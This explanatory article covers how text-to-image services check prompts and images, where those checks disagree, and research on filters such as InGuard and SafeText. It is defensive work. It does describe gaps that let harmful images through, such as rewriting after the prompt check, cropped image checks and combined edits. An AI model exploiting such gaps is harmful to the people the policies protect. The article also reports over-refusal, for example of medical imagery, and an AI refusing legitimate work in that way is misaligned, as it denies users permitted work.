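# Keeping safety checks consistent across the stages of a text-to-image system

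## How a text-to-image system checks a request

A text-to-image system generates an image from a written description, called the prompt. Services such as ChatGPT Images, and downloadable models such as Stable Diffusion, handle a request in stages: they receive the prompt, often rewrite it, encode it as numbers, generate an image from those numbers and deliver the result. Providers also have a safety policy, which might prohibit gore or fake photographs of real people, and they enforce it with checks. A check, also called a filter or guardrail, is any component that tests a prompt, an internal state of the generator or an image against the policy. Most services run several checks at different stages. Because each check examines different material, two checks can produce different results for the same request.

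### One request from prompt to picture

Suppose someone types "a heron by a canal, early morning". Qwen-Image-2.0, an image model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a good example of what happens next because its developers have publicly described every stage.

A seven-word prompt leaves most of the picture open, so a language model fills in details such as the light, the mist, the brickwork and where the bird stands. This step is called prompt rewriting. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers trained their rewriter. They reduced detailed image descriptions to short colloquial prompts, then trained a language model to reconstruct the descriptions from the prompts. In a second round, they fed the model's rewrites to the image generator and rewarded the ones that led to good pictures. The report lists rewards for visual consistency, aesthetic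 quality and some rule-based constraints on the text, but not for safety.

A rewriter's job is to invent details. This caused trouble in early versions of OpenAI's DALL·E 3, where rewriting sometimes added people to scenes, according to the company's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). In the heron example, the rewriter might add a jogger on the towpath. The rewriter can also be a separate component with its own upgrade schedule. *Lens* (2026) describes one called the Reasoner, which developers can swap without retraining the generator. This is convenient, but the wording that reaches every later stage can change suddenly while the image model stays the same.

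The image generator cannot use words, so a text encoder turns the rewritten prompt into an embedding, the list of numbers that steers the generator. In many current systems the encoder is itself a language model, and the embedding is made up of its last hidden states, the numbers in its final layer. Some developers first wrap the prompt in a fixed instruction. According to *i1* (2026), the earlier Qwen-Image model put an instruction to describe colors, shapes, textures and spatial relationships before the prompt, ran both through the encoder, and then discarded the instruction's numbers. The instruction still affects the remaining numbers, because this kind of encoder takes the preceding words into account when it computes each word's numbers.

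Next, the generator produces the image as a latent, a compressed numerical form that is later turned into pixels. Qwen-Image-2.0 shrinks each side by a factor of 16 and stores 64 numbers at each point, so an image of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels becomes a grid of 128 by 128. The grid holds about one million numbers, compared with 12.6 million color values in the full image.

The latent starts out as random noise, and the generator removes the noise bit by bit under the guidance of the embedding. This is denoising. A formula from the Qwen Team's training procedure describes the states in between:

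xₜ = (1 − t)x + tξ

Here x is the clean latent, ξ is the noise and t is the share of noise in the mixture. The full model takes 40 steps to go from pure noise (t = 1) to the clean latent of the heron (t = 0), and a faster version, which the team trained to imitate it, takes four. Each run starts from fresh noise, so the same prompt gives a different heron every time. A decoder then expands the finished latent into pixels, and the service delivers the image.

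### Where developers have put the checks

When OpenAI began previewing DALL·E 2 in April 2022, it checked requests before generating images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (May 2022) reports improved text filters, and its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* adds that the company rejected uploads with realistic faces. OpenAI also drew on its DALL·E 2 work for the blocklists (lists of forbidden terms) it later kept for DALL·E 3. Stable Diffusion checked the finished image. The research group CompVis added the weights of a safety checker to the model's public repository in August 2022. As *DiffGuard* (2024) describes it, the checker converts the image into an embedding with CLIP, a model that places pictures and texts in one numerical space, and compares the result with 17 fixed vectors for sensitive concepts. If the similarity to any of them exceeds a threshold, the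 system discards the image. According to the model card for *Stable Diffusion v1-5*, the developers intentionally hid the concepts to make reverse-engineering harder. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* has "More information needed" under both training data and evaluation. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski and colleagues (2023) declined to use the checker in their experiments because the checker flagged too many acceptable images. In October 2023, DALL·E 3 placed a language model between the user's prompt and the image model. GPT-4 rewrote prompts to get richer pictures, and OpenAI also used the rewriting to enforce policy, for instance by removing the names of public figures. By April 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the company used text classifiers before the image model and a reasoning model that checked both inputs and outputs.

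### The checks in ChatGPT Images 2.5

The successor keeps that layout but changes how it begins. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), a large language model checks each request before it reaches the image model and refuses any that violate the policy. Next comes a safety monitor, a single model that reads both text and images and that OpenAI trained to reason about the intent behind a prompt and about OpenAI's content policies. The monitor checks all text and images entering the image tool and can stop the generation there (input blocking). If the user has uploaded a picture, such as a photo of the canal, the system also analyzes the prompt and picture together to catch malicious edits. Finally, the monitor checks the finished image before the user sees it (output blocking).

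Prompt checks are limited because they run before the image exists. OpenAI found that an early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally drew public figures the prompt had not named. Checking those prompts could not have revealed the problem, and the company added a classifier for finished images. Prompts that look unsafe can also produce safe images, which made the labels noisy when OpenAI labeled training images as safe or unsafe based on their prompts.

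The result of a check also depends on which prompt it receives. If it runs on the user's own words, it misses the jogger that the rewriter adds afterwards. OpenAI's monitor covers all text that enters the image tool, which presumably includes the rewritten prompt, though the company does not say so explicitly.

The combined analysis is needed because text and images that are harmless separately can be harmful together. A photo of a real person and an instruction to change someone's clothing are each unobjectionable, but together they can be an attempt at a sexual deepfake. A system that checks text and image separately would pass both. The combined check still examines only the inputs, so it has to predict what edit the generator will make.

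Output blocking examines the actual picture, which resolves many questions but not why someone wants it. Nudity in a medical illustration and nudity in pornography may differ more in purpose than in appearance. An output check may also receive less of the picture than its designers assume. OpenAI tested its DALL·E 3 classifier for sexual imagery on 64 offensive images, many of which contained only a small offensive area. The first version caught one. After OpenAI cleaned the training data, improved the settings and added training images with small pasted-in regions, the classifier caught 41 using only a center crop of each image. It caught 50 when given three crops of each image.

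OpenAI lists no check on the embedding or any denoising step, the stages between the prompt and the finished image. Alibaba AAIG's *InGuard* (2026) criticizes conventional designs for this gap. In those designs, a separate and usually small language model judges the prompt, so the check and the generator interpret the same words through different encoders. The image check then runs only after the system has spent the compute to generate the whole image. The team is promoting a rival design, but OpenAI's move to a large language model for the first check addresses only the complaint about small encoders, and the output check in Images 2.5 still has to wait for the finished image.

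Not every provider applies every rule to both the prompt and the image. In Google Cloud's table of filter codes for image generation on Vertex AI, hate, sexual content and violence have codes for both. Dangerous content, personal information, toxic language and vulgar language have codes for the prompt only, and faces that the customer's settings disallow have a code for the image only. The image-only code makes sense because a setting that forbids faces is easiest to apply to a picture. Treating personal information as a prompt-only category is harder to justify now that models such as Qwen-Image-2.0 can render entire slides and posters, which can contain details such as a home address.

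### Consistent is not the same as strict

Enforcement is consistent when a policy leads to the same outcome for the same content, whichever stage, product or model version handles it. Strictness is how much the provider refuses. People often confuse the two and try to fix an inconsistent system by tightening one check, which may only widen the gap between that check and the others.

High agreement between two safety checks shows little if both let nearly everything through. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) reports a case close to this. The benchmark sends culture-specific test prompts, which a good filter ought to stop, through five open image models that share one prompt filter and have an image filter each. The prompt filter passed 98.9% of them, and the image filters passed between 95.0% and 98.9%, depending on the model. The two filters therefore gave the same verdict on roughly 95% of the prompts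 or more, almost always by letting them through. The figures for four of the five models also imply that whenever one filter blocked a request, the other passed it.

*What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression* (2025) reports the opposite case. The researchers used Google's Gemini to alter sensitive pictures in people's feeds, and Gemini was strict enough that it sometimes refused lawful material such as medical imagery. But results varied when they sent identical prompts and inputs again, and in most cases a retry was enough to get the picture. Refusals that a retry can overturn delay legitimate users and do little else.

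The researchers give no rates for this and did not find the cause. One fairly benign explanation is that Gemini may start each picture from fresh noise, as Qwen-Image-2.0 does. Identical requests would then produce different images, and an output check could be applying the same standard to pictures that really do differ. Whether this counts as inconsistent depends on whether "the same content" means the same request or the same picture. The person who wanted the medical image will call it inconsistent either way, but anyone auditing a system has to decide which meaning to use before counting cases.

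### Counting what a check gets right

For example, a service that forbids gore might receive ten requests, four of which ask for gore. The other six are fine, including the heron and a surgical diagram for a nursing course. The checks refuse three of the four gore requests and also the surgical diagram.

Recall is the share of violating cases that the checks catch, here three out of four, or 75%. The fourth gore request, which got through, is a miss. The surgical diagram is a false refusal, because the policy allows it but the service refused it. The service falsely refused one of the six permissible requests, or about 17%. Both figures are necessary to describe the service, because a provider can reach 100% recall by refusing all ten requests.

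The example counts requests that violate the policy, whereas OpenAI counted images for Images 2.0. It used a grading model to classify which generated images broke the policy, then calculated the share of those that its checks would have caught. The combined recall in the standard mode was 96.1%. This figure excludes any gory prompt that happens to produce a harmless image, though a count of requests would treat that prompt as a violation and refusing it as a success. Both methods are defensible, but their results are not directly comparable.

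Recall also doesn't measure consistency. Suppose the provider offers the same image model in an app and through a programming interface, with somewhat different checks on each, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 3. Each product catches three of the four gore requests, so both have a recall of 75%. But the app misses the second request and the interface misses the fourth, so half of the forbidden requests get different answers in the two products. A person with access to both can get either of those requests through, which lowers the provider's real recall for that person to 50%.

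## Finding where the checks disagree

A recall figure shows how much a service misses, but not where in the pipeline the misses arise. Locating them requires an inventory of everything that happens to a request and what each check receives.

### Taking the inventory

To find where the checks disagree, a reviewer can start by listing every transformation, meaning any step that changes the content or form of the request, such as translation or file conversion. For each one, the reviewer can note which check last examined the content before it, and in what form, then ask what could change after that check.

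*Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applies two older safety engineering methods to text-to-image development. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines how each part of a system could fail. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) maps the parts and how they interact. The inventory is closer to STPA, because checks can disagree while every part works as intended. For example, a rewriter that adds a jogger to the heron scene is working as intended, and the prompt check correctly judged the words it received.

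The table below works through a service with two checks, one on the user's prompt and one on the finished image.

| Transformation | Last check before it | What could change | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model rewrites the prompt | Prompt check, on the user's words | The rewriter adds people, objects or lettering, or drops a qualification | Image check |
| The text encoder turns the rewritten prompt into an embedding | Prompt check, on the user's words | The encoder interprets the words differently from the check | Image check |
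| The generator denoises the latent | Prompt check, on the user's words | The generator fills in details that the prompt left open | Image check |
| The decoder turns the latent into pixels | Prompt check, on the user's words | Faces and lettering become recognizable | Image check |
| The image check shrinks or crops its own copy | None on the picture | Small areas vanish from the copy but stay in the picture | Image check, on the reduced copy |
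| The service prepares the file for delivery | Image check, on the reduced copy | The service converts the format or joins frames into an animation | None |

The second column has the same entry four times, and it refers to words the generator never receives. Everything from the rewriter to the decoder therefore depends on the image check. Adding a prompt check after the rewriter would improve three of those rows. The cropping row is easy to overlook because cropping happens inside a check, but it is why OpenAI's DALL·E 3 classifier caught fewer offensive images with one crop than with three.

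Each row should also have a matching record of the content before and after the change. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose something similar for AI systems in general. They argue that new questions about information's origin and accuracy arise each time a system transforms it, and they specify the minimum fields to record at each stage.

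An inventory goes out of date quickly. OpenAI released Images 2.5 in September 2026 and Images 2.6 by early November. Mediasat's *OpenAI's new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reports that the new version can also export images in a vector format and lets developers set how much the model plans a scene before generating it. Each of these features needs its own row in the inventory. To make an animation, the model draws a sheet of sequential frames, which then play as a loop. A check could examine the sheet, the separate frames or the loop, but only the loop contains the movement.

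### Using the service's records

The records show which of the possible disagreements in the inventory actually occur. In live traffic, the most useful cases are requests where the prompt passed but the service then blocked the image.

The opposite case doesn't show up in live traffic, because a blocked prompt produces no image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* evaluation starts from violating images and counts those that the prompt check would have caught but the image check would have missed. To do the same, a provider has to let the generator run in tests even when the prompt check flags the prompt. Requests that pass both checks look like ordinary traffic, so finding the harmful ones requires a human reviewer, a user report or a separate grading model.

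### The check and the generator interpret the same text differently

Developers often train the prompt check and the text encoder separately. The check learns to sort prompts into allowed and forbidden, while the encoder learns to represent them for other purposes, so the two can interpret the same prompt differently. *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) reports discrepancies of this kind between DALL·E 3's language model and the CLIP embedding that guided image generation.

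This appears in the records as a prompt that passed and an image that the service blocked. A rewriter that changed the prompt after the check produces the same record. If the text that the check examined is identical to the text that the encoder received, rewriting is not the cause.

One defense is to base the verdict on the generator's activations. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a detector for *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* that uses activations from three points in the first 15 of 50 denoising steps. They compared it with other methods on five open generators, setting each method to flag 5% of harmless prompts. The detector caught 92% to 96% of the unsafe prompts, depending on the generator. An ordinary text classifier caught 25%, and Latent Guard, which works on text-encoder embeddings, caught 40% to 43%.

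The text classifier's worst score, 11%, was on nudity prompts from I2P, a general collection, so the many test prompts from attack collections don't fully explain its result. The detector's main drawback is upkeep, since it must be fitted separately for every generator and every forbidden concept.

### The prompt changes after the check

A check on the user's words misses whatever the rewriter adds. This mismatch is the easiest to find because there are two versions of the text to compare. Running the same check on both shows how often the verdict changes. To fix the mismatch, the system should check the prompt in the form the encoder receives. It should also keep checking the original, because rewriting can remove evidence of what the user wanted.

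Some defenses are themselves rewriters. *DiSCO* (2026) places a module in front of an unmodified image system and replaces the prompt p with a new prompt p\*, subject to

Sem(p\*, p) ≥ τ

Here Sem measures similarity of meaning and τ is the minimum the module must keep. The module chooses p\* based partly on the images the system tends to produce, which text-only defenses don't take into account. However, the system's own prompt check now receives p\* instead of the user's words. This works for judging the image to be generated but is bad for judging the user's intent, so the inventory should list the module as another transformation.

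### The check covers some languages worse than others

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, measured how much a safety check's verdict depends on the variety of English in the prompt. They took 4,616 prompts in Standard American English, about half of them harmful, and used a language model to translate each into five other varieties. NSFW-T, an open-source text classifier, flagged 16% of the harmless prompts in the standard version, 44% in Chicano English and 32% in African American Vernacular English. OpenAI's moderation service instead missed harmful prompts, catching 30% of them in the standard version and up to 4.6 percentage points fewer in the other varieties.

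Unfamiliar spelling does not explain the false flags. When the researchers added random typos that shifted the CLIP embedding by the same amount, NSFW-T's false flags hardly changed. The images do not justify the different verdicts either, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced about equally harmful images for prompts in every variety.

An image check does not depend on the language of the prompt, so a service can use it to compare how well its prompt check works in different languages. For each language, the service can calculate the share of passed prompts whose images it then blocked. A high share suggests a weak prompt check for that language, though speakers of different languages may also ask for different things. Testing the same prompts in translation distinguishes these explanations and also reveals false refusals, which the share of blocked images cannot.

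Better training data is the main defense. When Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on standard English alone, its accuracy averaged 95% but was only 68% for the group it served worst. Once other varieties of English made up 1% of the training data, the average gap in false flags fell from 11.5 points to about 0.1. That result is probably too optimistic, because the same language model translated the training and test prompts. The classifier may have learned patterns specific to that model's translations, and prompts from real speakers could be harder to classify.

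*CREST* (2025) avoids collecting training data for every language. It groups 100 languages into clusters and trains a text check on 13 well-resourced languages drawn from them. *CultureGuard* (2025) also adapts its training examples to local culture, producing 386,661 samples in nine languages. It reports that most open language models score lower on safety outside English, with the largest gaps in small models. This is a concern for services that use a small model as the prompt check. A service could instead translate every prompt into English before checking it, but if the encoder still receives the original, the check and the generator are working from different texts.

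### The harm arises from a combination

Separate checks on a prompt and an uploaded picture will miss an edit that is harmful only when the two are combined. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, tested whether image editing systems take the picture into account at all. They paired 660 images, half of them unsafe, with nine fixed instructions. Three instructions were neutral, three asked the system to make the picture safer, and three had harmful intent.

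Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused 87.1% of the harmful instructions, and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini refused 81.6%. Whether the picture was safe or unsafe changed these rates by less than half a percentage point. When the instruction was neutral and the picture unsafe, the systems refused only 24.2% and 22.4% of requests, respectively. Both also refused about a fifth of the requests to make an unsafe picture safer, which is hard to justify.

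The low refusal rates for neutral edits are more debatable because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, brightening a violent picture may add no new harm. Their benchmark applied the same nine instructions to every picture, so it doesn't target pairs that are harmless separately but harmful together. It does show that the verdicts depended mostly on the text, and a system that judges this way is poorly suited to catching harmful combinations. Both models are older than Images 2.5, which checks the prompt and picture together.

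Sexual content was the exception, with Gemini allowing 65.2% of edits to safe pictures and 24.4% of edits to unsafe ones. For hateful content, OpenAI's model allowed slightly more edits to unsafe pictures than to safe ones. The researchers suggest that classifiers for sexual images are more mature. If so, a combined check is feasible, but providers will have to build its coverage one category at a time.

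A provider can make the same comparison with its own records by grouping requests that have the same instruction. If the requests in each group always get the same verdict, whatever the picture, the picture isn't influencing the verdict.

A series of edits can also end in something the policy forbids, even though each edit may pass when the check receives only the latest instruction and picture. Yang and colleagues tested only single edits. Mediasat reports that one version of Images 2.6 keeps characters and products more consistent across successive edits, which makes longer series more practical. Because the records show only passes, the provider has to rerun the check on the original upload, all the instructions and the final picture together to find these cases. If the verdict changes, the live check needs the same history. OpenAI reviews conversations afterwards for signs of biological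 misuse and can suspend an account as a result, but it cannot recall a picture the user already has.

### The harm is visible only in the finished image

A text check cannot determine what the picture will contain, even when the user's intent is obvious, because each run fills in the details the prompt leaves out differently. OpenAI wrote prompts to provoke violations from its Images 2.5 Sunburst model, and 77% of them still led to safe pictures.

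A team can find these cases by generating several images from each prompt whose image the service blocked. If only some of the images break the policy, the harm comes from details the generator filled in. A stricter prompt check would block the harmless images too. An output check is a better defense if it receives the whole image at a size where small details and lettering are legible. A check during denoising can stop some of these images sooner.

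### No check has a concept for the harm

A check can only find harms that its policy or training data cover, so adding checks with the same gap will not help. For example, checks for violent, sexual or hateful content may all miss a false claim, such as an invented headline on a realistic newspaper page.

In *False Claims, Credible Images*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 1,000 false claims about real people, organizations, places and events, after five annotators had reviewed them. They put each claim into ten formats, including newspaper pages, official documents and chat records, which made 10,000 prompts, and tested four commercial generators. GPT-5.4 scored each picture from 1 to 5 for how convincingly it presented the claim, and only a 5 counted as a full presentation. xAI's Grok Imagen 2.0 fully presented 89% of the claims, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 77%, ByteDance's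 Seedream 5.0 Flash 73% and Google's Nano Banana 2 56%.

Documentary-style photographs had the lowest rate on every generator. Ye and colleagues attribute this to stronger safeguards, but the reason may be that a photograph with little text is a poor way to state a claim.

When the researchers asked directly whether the claims were true, GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 identified every one as misinformation, but nothing in the pipeline made them do this check before generating an image. Grok Imagen 2.0 identified 58% of the claims and Seedream 5.0 Flash 46%, so missing knowledge is part of the problem for those two models.

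The researchers then tested three input filters, three output filters and an instruction to verify the claim first. The table gives their interception rates in percent. For comparison, the first row gives the share of attempts that did not fully present the claim when the researchers added no defense.

| Defense | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana 2 | Grok Imagen 2.0 | Seedream 5.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
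| None added | 23.0 | 44.2 | 10.6 | 26.8 |
| Input: keyword filter | 8.8 | 21.3 | 11.4 | 18.5 |
| Input: NSFW text classifier | 1.7 | 22.9 | 8.3 | 37.8 |
| Input: GPT-4o-mini prompt checker | 11.6 | 24.7 | 7.8 | 26.2 |
| Output: Stable Diffusion safety checker | 7.9 | 30.6 | 10.9 | 27.6 |
| Output: Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images | 31.4 | 48.3 | 32.5 | 56.6 |
| Output: GPT-4o image checker | 10.7 | 32.4 | 8.6 | 28.2 |
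| Verify the claim first | 76.2 | 93.0 | 35.7 | 68.4 |

The filter figures are rough. Ye and colleagues count an attempt as intercepted if it falls short of a full presentation, so no filter should score below the first row, yet many do. The filter rows presumably include only the attempts each filter blocked. The input filters' scores also vary between generators, although these filters check only the prompt. Even so, five of the six filters never caught more than 38% of attempts, and Q16 let through more than half on three of the four generators.

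For the last row, the researchers put a short instruction before each prompt, telling the model to verify the central claim from its own knowledge and to refuse if the claim was false, misleading or impossible to verify. Fiction and satire were exempt. Incomplete pictures count as interceptions in this row, so it should be compared with the first row. The instruction raised the interception rate by 53 points on GPT-Image-2, 49 on Nano Banana 2, 42 on Seedream 5.0 Flash and 25 on Grok Imagen 2.0. But GPT-Image-2 still fully presented about 24% of the claims, even though it had identified all of them as false when asked.

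Ye and colleagues do not report how many legitimate requests the instruction blocks. In a separate test, the four models correctly accepted 93% to 99% of true claims, which is encouraging, but the instruction also makes a model reject any claim it can't verify. A poster announcing that a school fair starts at noon on Saturday is true and harmless, but no model could confirm it from memory. A provider would have to limit the rule to claims of public importance or, as the researchers suggest, check claims against reliable sources before generating the image.

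Every check passes these requests, so the records contain no disagreement to investigate. The evidence has to come from complaints, or from reviewers who sample delivered pictures and ask what harm each could do. OpenAI describes a similar change in its evaluations, from matching content against a list of categories to assessing the risk of harmful outcomes. Once a provider has found a new harm and written a rule for it, the checks still have to apply that rule. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, test how well an image check carries over from one policy to another. They had planned to edit safe pictures into harmful ones and harmful pictures into safe ones, but their editing tool refused to produce explicitly harmful content.

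## Giving every check the same policy and the same view of the prompt

Two checks can enforce different policies even when the provider has written only one. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran four safety classifiers on the same generated images. The strictest labeled 19.3% unsafe and the most lenient 9.2%, because the classifiers cover different harms and use different thresholds. A provider that used one of them on uploads and another on finished images would get conflicting results for some of the same images.

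To prevent this, the provider has to turn each written rule into labels that every check can apply. The prompt check and the generator also need to interpret the prompt the same way, which depends largely on the embedding the prompt check uses.

### One rule, two sets of labels

Alibaba's developers published the labels behind *InGuard*, so it is possible to follow one rule through both checks. They grade prompts for pornography and gore from 0 to 5, and images from 0 to 2. The prompt grades predict what the picture would contain, while the image grades describe what is visible. These are the labels for gore:

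| Grade | Prompt | Image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing violent | No violence or gore |
| 1 | Violent action, no described harm | Violence without visible blood |
| 2 | Harm without blood | Any visible blood, dismemberment, exposed organs, corpses, skeletons or zombies |
| 3 | Dark atmosphere or dangerous objects, no harmful action | (not used) |
| 4 | Visible wounds with bleeding | (not used) |
| 5 | Dismemberment, exposed organs, corpses or skeletal remains | (not used) |

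A prompt counts as risky at grade 2 or above, while an image counts as unsafe only at grade 2. If someone asks for a stage duel in which one knight stabs another, with no blood, the prompt gets grade 2 and counts as risky. An image that follows the prompt gets grade 1 and counts as safe, so the two checks disagree even though both applied their labels correctly.

The prompt grades are also out of order. A rusty axe in a dark barn gets grade 3, while the stabbing gets grade 2. None of InGuard's published thresholds falls between these two grades, but a provider that chose to block grade 3 and above would block the barn prompt and allow the stabbing. The image labels make no exception for purpose. Any visible blood counts as gore, so a surgical diagram for a nursing course could be labeled unsafe. An anatomy poster with a skeleton could be too.

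The two sides often disagree in the results. Among requests that produced safe images without any guardrail, InGuard's prompt classifier flagged between 35% and 47%, depending on the generator. This is partly because generators often draw something milder than the prompt describes, and probably also because the prompt labels are broader.

A better way to write the labels is to describe the forbidden picture first and derive both sets from that description. For example, a provider's rule might be "no graphic injury, except in medical or educational illustrations". Its labels could look like this:

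| Grade | The prompt asks for | The image contains | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injury, or an injury in a medical or teaching illustration | No injury, or a clinical depiction of one | Allow |
| 1 | Violence or injury without graphic detail | Violence, or a little blood | Allow |
| 2 | A scene that may include graphic injury but doesn't need it | Graphic injury in a minor part of the picture | Correct |
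| 3 | Graphic injury as the subject | Graphic injury as the subject | Block |

The bloodless duel now gets grade 1 from both checks. A medieval battlefield gets grade 2, so the system steers the generator away from wounds and then checks the result. If the picture still gets grade 2, the system can try once more and then block it.

The surgical diagram is harder because the picture alone may not show its purpose. The prompt check can give it grade 0 because the prompt mentions the nursing course, so the image check should receive the prompt and its grade along with the picture. The image label still requires a clinical depiction, so a stated medical purpose can't excuse a gory picture.

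### The response belongs in the policy

If the policy lists grades without responses, whoever sets up each check will choose the responses, and those choices will become inconsistent. InGuard blocks the worst prompts, corrects the embeddings of risky ones and lets the rest through, but its blocking threshold for gore varies by generator: grade 2 and above for Qwen-Image-2512 and InternVL-U, grade 4 and above for HunyuanImage-2.1 and FLUX.2-klein, and only grade 5 for Z-Image-Turbo. It therefore blocks a grade 3 gore prompt on two of the models and tries to produce a safe picture on the other three.

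There may be a good reason to set different thresholds for different models, since correction works better on some generators than on others. But anyone who uses two of these models will get different outcomes for the same request. A provider that tunes thresholds for each model should aim for the same outcome on all of them.

Some systems correct the image for every prompt they flag instead of refusing the prompt. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) describes a classifier that measures how close a prompt's CLIP embedding is to those of known malicious and benign prompts. Prompts classified as benign go straight to the generator, and the rest go to a mechanism that finds and cleans up unsafe regions of the image.

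Correcting the prompt works well for the battlefield, because the user probably wants the battle more than the wounds. It works poorly when the user asks for gore itself, because they get a picture they didn't ask for and no explanation. InGuard also corrects prompts for the five cartoon characters on its restricted list and never blocks them for the character alone. This is reasonable because another character can often fill the same role in the scene.

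OpenAI describes only refusals and blocks for Images 2.5. With no correction available, the provider has to either allow or reject each borderline request. Where the threshold sits therefore matters more, and a small difference between two checks is more likely to change what the user gets.

### Classifying the generator's own embedding

Good labels do not help if the check misinterprets the prompt. To address this, InGuard classifies the embedding that the generator's text encoder has already computed.

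The encoder produces one vector (a list of numbers) for each token, which is a word or part of a word. It may also add padding, meaning filler tokens that bring short prompts up to a standard length. Because prompts differ in length, InGuard averages the vectors into one and uses a mask to leave out the padding:

ē = Σ mᵢeᵢ / Σ mᵢ

Here eᵢ is the vector for token i, and mᵢ is 1 for a real token and 0 for padding. In practice, vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same with two. Suppose a prompt has three tokens with the vectors (2, 0), (4, 2) and (0, 4), followed by one padding token with the vector (8, 8). The masked average, also called masked mean pooling, gives (2, 2). Without the mask, the average would be (3.5, 3.5), and the verdict would depend partly on the amount of padding. If a generator supplies no mask, InGuard averages all the vectors.

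The averaged vector then goes into a small neural network with shared first layers and three separate output layers, called heads. One head predicts the pornography grade, one the gore grade, and one the character code, which distinguishes the five restricted characters from related and unrelated ones. The team trained the three heads together, so the shared layers had to pick out information useful for every task.

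For comparison, the team trained classifiers on mE5 and mBERT, two compact multilingual text encoders separate from the generator. The table gives the share of prompts that each classifier labeled exactly right and the share of harmless prompts that it flagged as risky.

| Classifier | Parameters (millions) | Pornography (%) | Gore (%) | Characters (%) | False flags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
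| mBERT | 181.8 | 89.2 | 92.6 | 96.1 | 13.1 |
| mE5 | 282.0 | 90.7 | 93.7 | 97.2 | 8.0 |
| InGuard, across five generators | 5.8–15.8 | 93.0–93.8 | 95.2–95.8 | 98.2–98.8 | 3.8–6.6 |

InGuard also caught 1.0 to 2.8 percentage points more of the requests that led to unsafe images than mE5 did. The improvement is modest, but it takes little extra computation, because the encoder has to process the prompt anyway and the check adds only the small network.

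It is less clear that the improvement comes from sharing an encoder with the generator. Four of the five generators use encoders with four to eight billion parameters, while the mE5 encoder has 278 million. A larger encoder would probably do better whether or not the generator used it. The team could have separated the two effects by training the same small network on a large encoder that the generator does not use. The distinction hardly matters to a provider choosing between InGuard and a small separate classifier, but a provider that already runs a large language model as its prompt check can't conclude from these results that InGuard would be more accurate.

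Averaging also has a drawback, because one short phrase in a long rewritten prompt contributes only a small part of the average. The encoder partly offsets this, since each token's vector also reflects the words around it. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses only the vector for the token that marks the end of the prompt. In Stable Diffusion's encoder, this token draws on all the words before it and works as a summary.

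SafeGuider missed at most 5.5% of the unsafe prompts in collections not used for its training, while an open-source text classifier missed up to 47.7%. SafeGuider also flagged only 0.15% of harmless captions from COCO, a standard collection of photographs with descriptions, compared with 35% for the text classifier. However, those captions were plain descriptions of ordinary photographs, while many of the unsafe prompts came from communities that write elaborate image prompts, so SafeGuider may have learned to recognize the style of writing as well as the content. InGuard's higher rate of false flags is more informative because its harmless test prompts include cases close to the forbidden categories.

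GuardT2I, another method in the comparison, uses a language model to turn the embedding back into words before judging it. This is useful for reviewers, who can't read an embedding's 768 numbers. But it refused 48% of the harmless captions in one collection and 73% in another.

### Retraining the text encoder

A classifier leaves the embedding unchanged. *SafeText* (Hu, Jiang and Gong, 2025) instead retrains the text encoder, but not the image generator, so that unsafe prompts no longer steer the generator toward nudity.

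Their training has two aims. Safe prompts should keep nearly the same embeddings, and unsafe prompts should get very different ones. The team combined the aims in one quantity to minimize:

D + λC

D is the average distance between the old and new embeddings of safe prompts. C is the average absolute cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings of unsafe prompts, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Because the formula uses the absolute value, C is lowest when each new unsafe embedding is at right angles to the old one.

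The team chose the embedding's direction because it matters more than its length. In a separate experiment, they changed the embeddings of unsafe prompts by the same amount in two ways. Rotating the embeddings removed 99.3% of the nudity, while lengthening them removed 35.7%.

Hu and colleagues used their method, SafeText, to train the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts from Civitai, a site where users share images and prompts. They counted exposed body parts in the generated images with NudeNet, an open-source nudity detector. SafeText reduced the count by 98.7% to 99.4% on four collections of unsafe prompts. On five other generators, the reductions ranged from 90.2% to 99.6%.

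SafeText's retrained encoder still changed images from safe prompts, but less than the six other methods tested. Its images differed from the originals by about 0.21 on LPIPS, a score for the visual difference between two images, where 0 means identical. The other methods scored between 0.50 and 0.67.

A reduction in body parts doesn't give the share of unsafe images that remained, so it doesn't measure recall, and it covers only one kind of harm. Hu and colleagues found many safe prompts in I2P, so they used GPT-4o to filter the collection and kept 229 prompts. This affects how to interpret SafeGuider's results, because its evaluation treats its I2P prompts as unsafe. If some of those prompts were safe, some of SafeGuider's apparent catches were false flags.

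SafeText has a more basic limitation for consistent enforcement, because it never judges whether a prompt is unsafe and so gives the provider no decision to record. Its training pushes an unsafe embedding away from its old direction without specifying a new one, so the user just gets a different picture. SafeText also changes the input to any classifier that uses the embedding. The provider would have to retrain that classifier and, as with rewritten prompts, keep checking the original prompt for intent.

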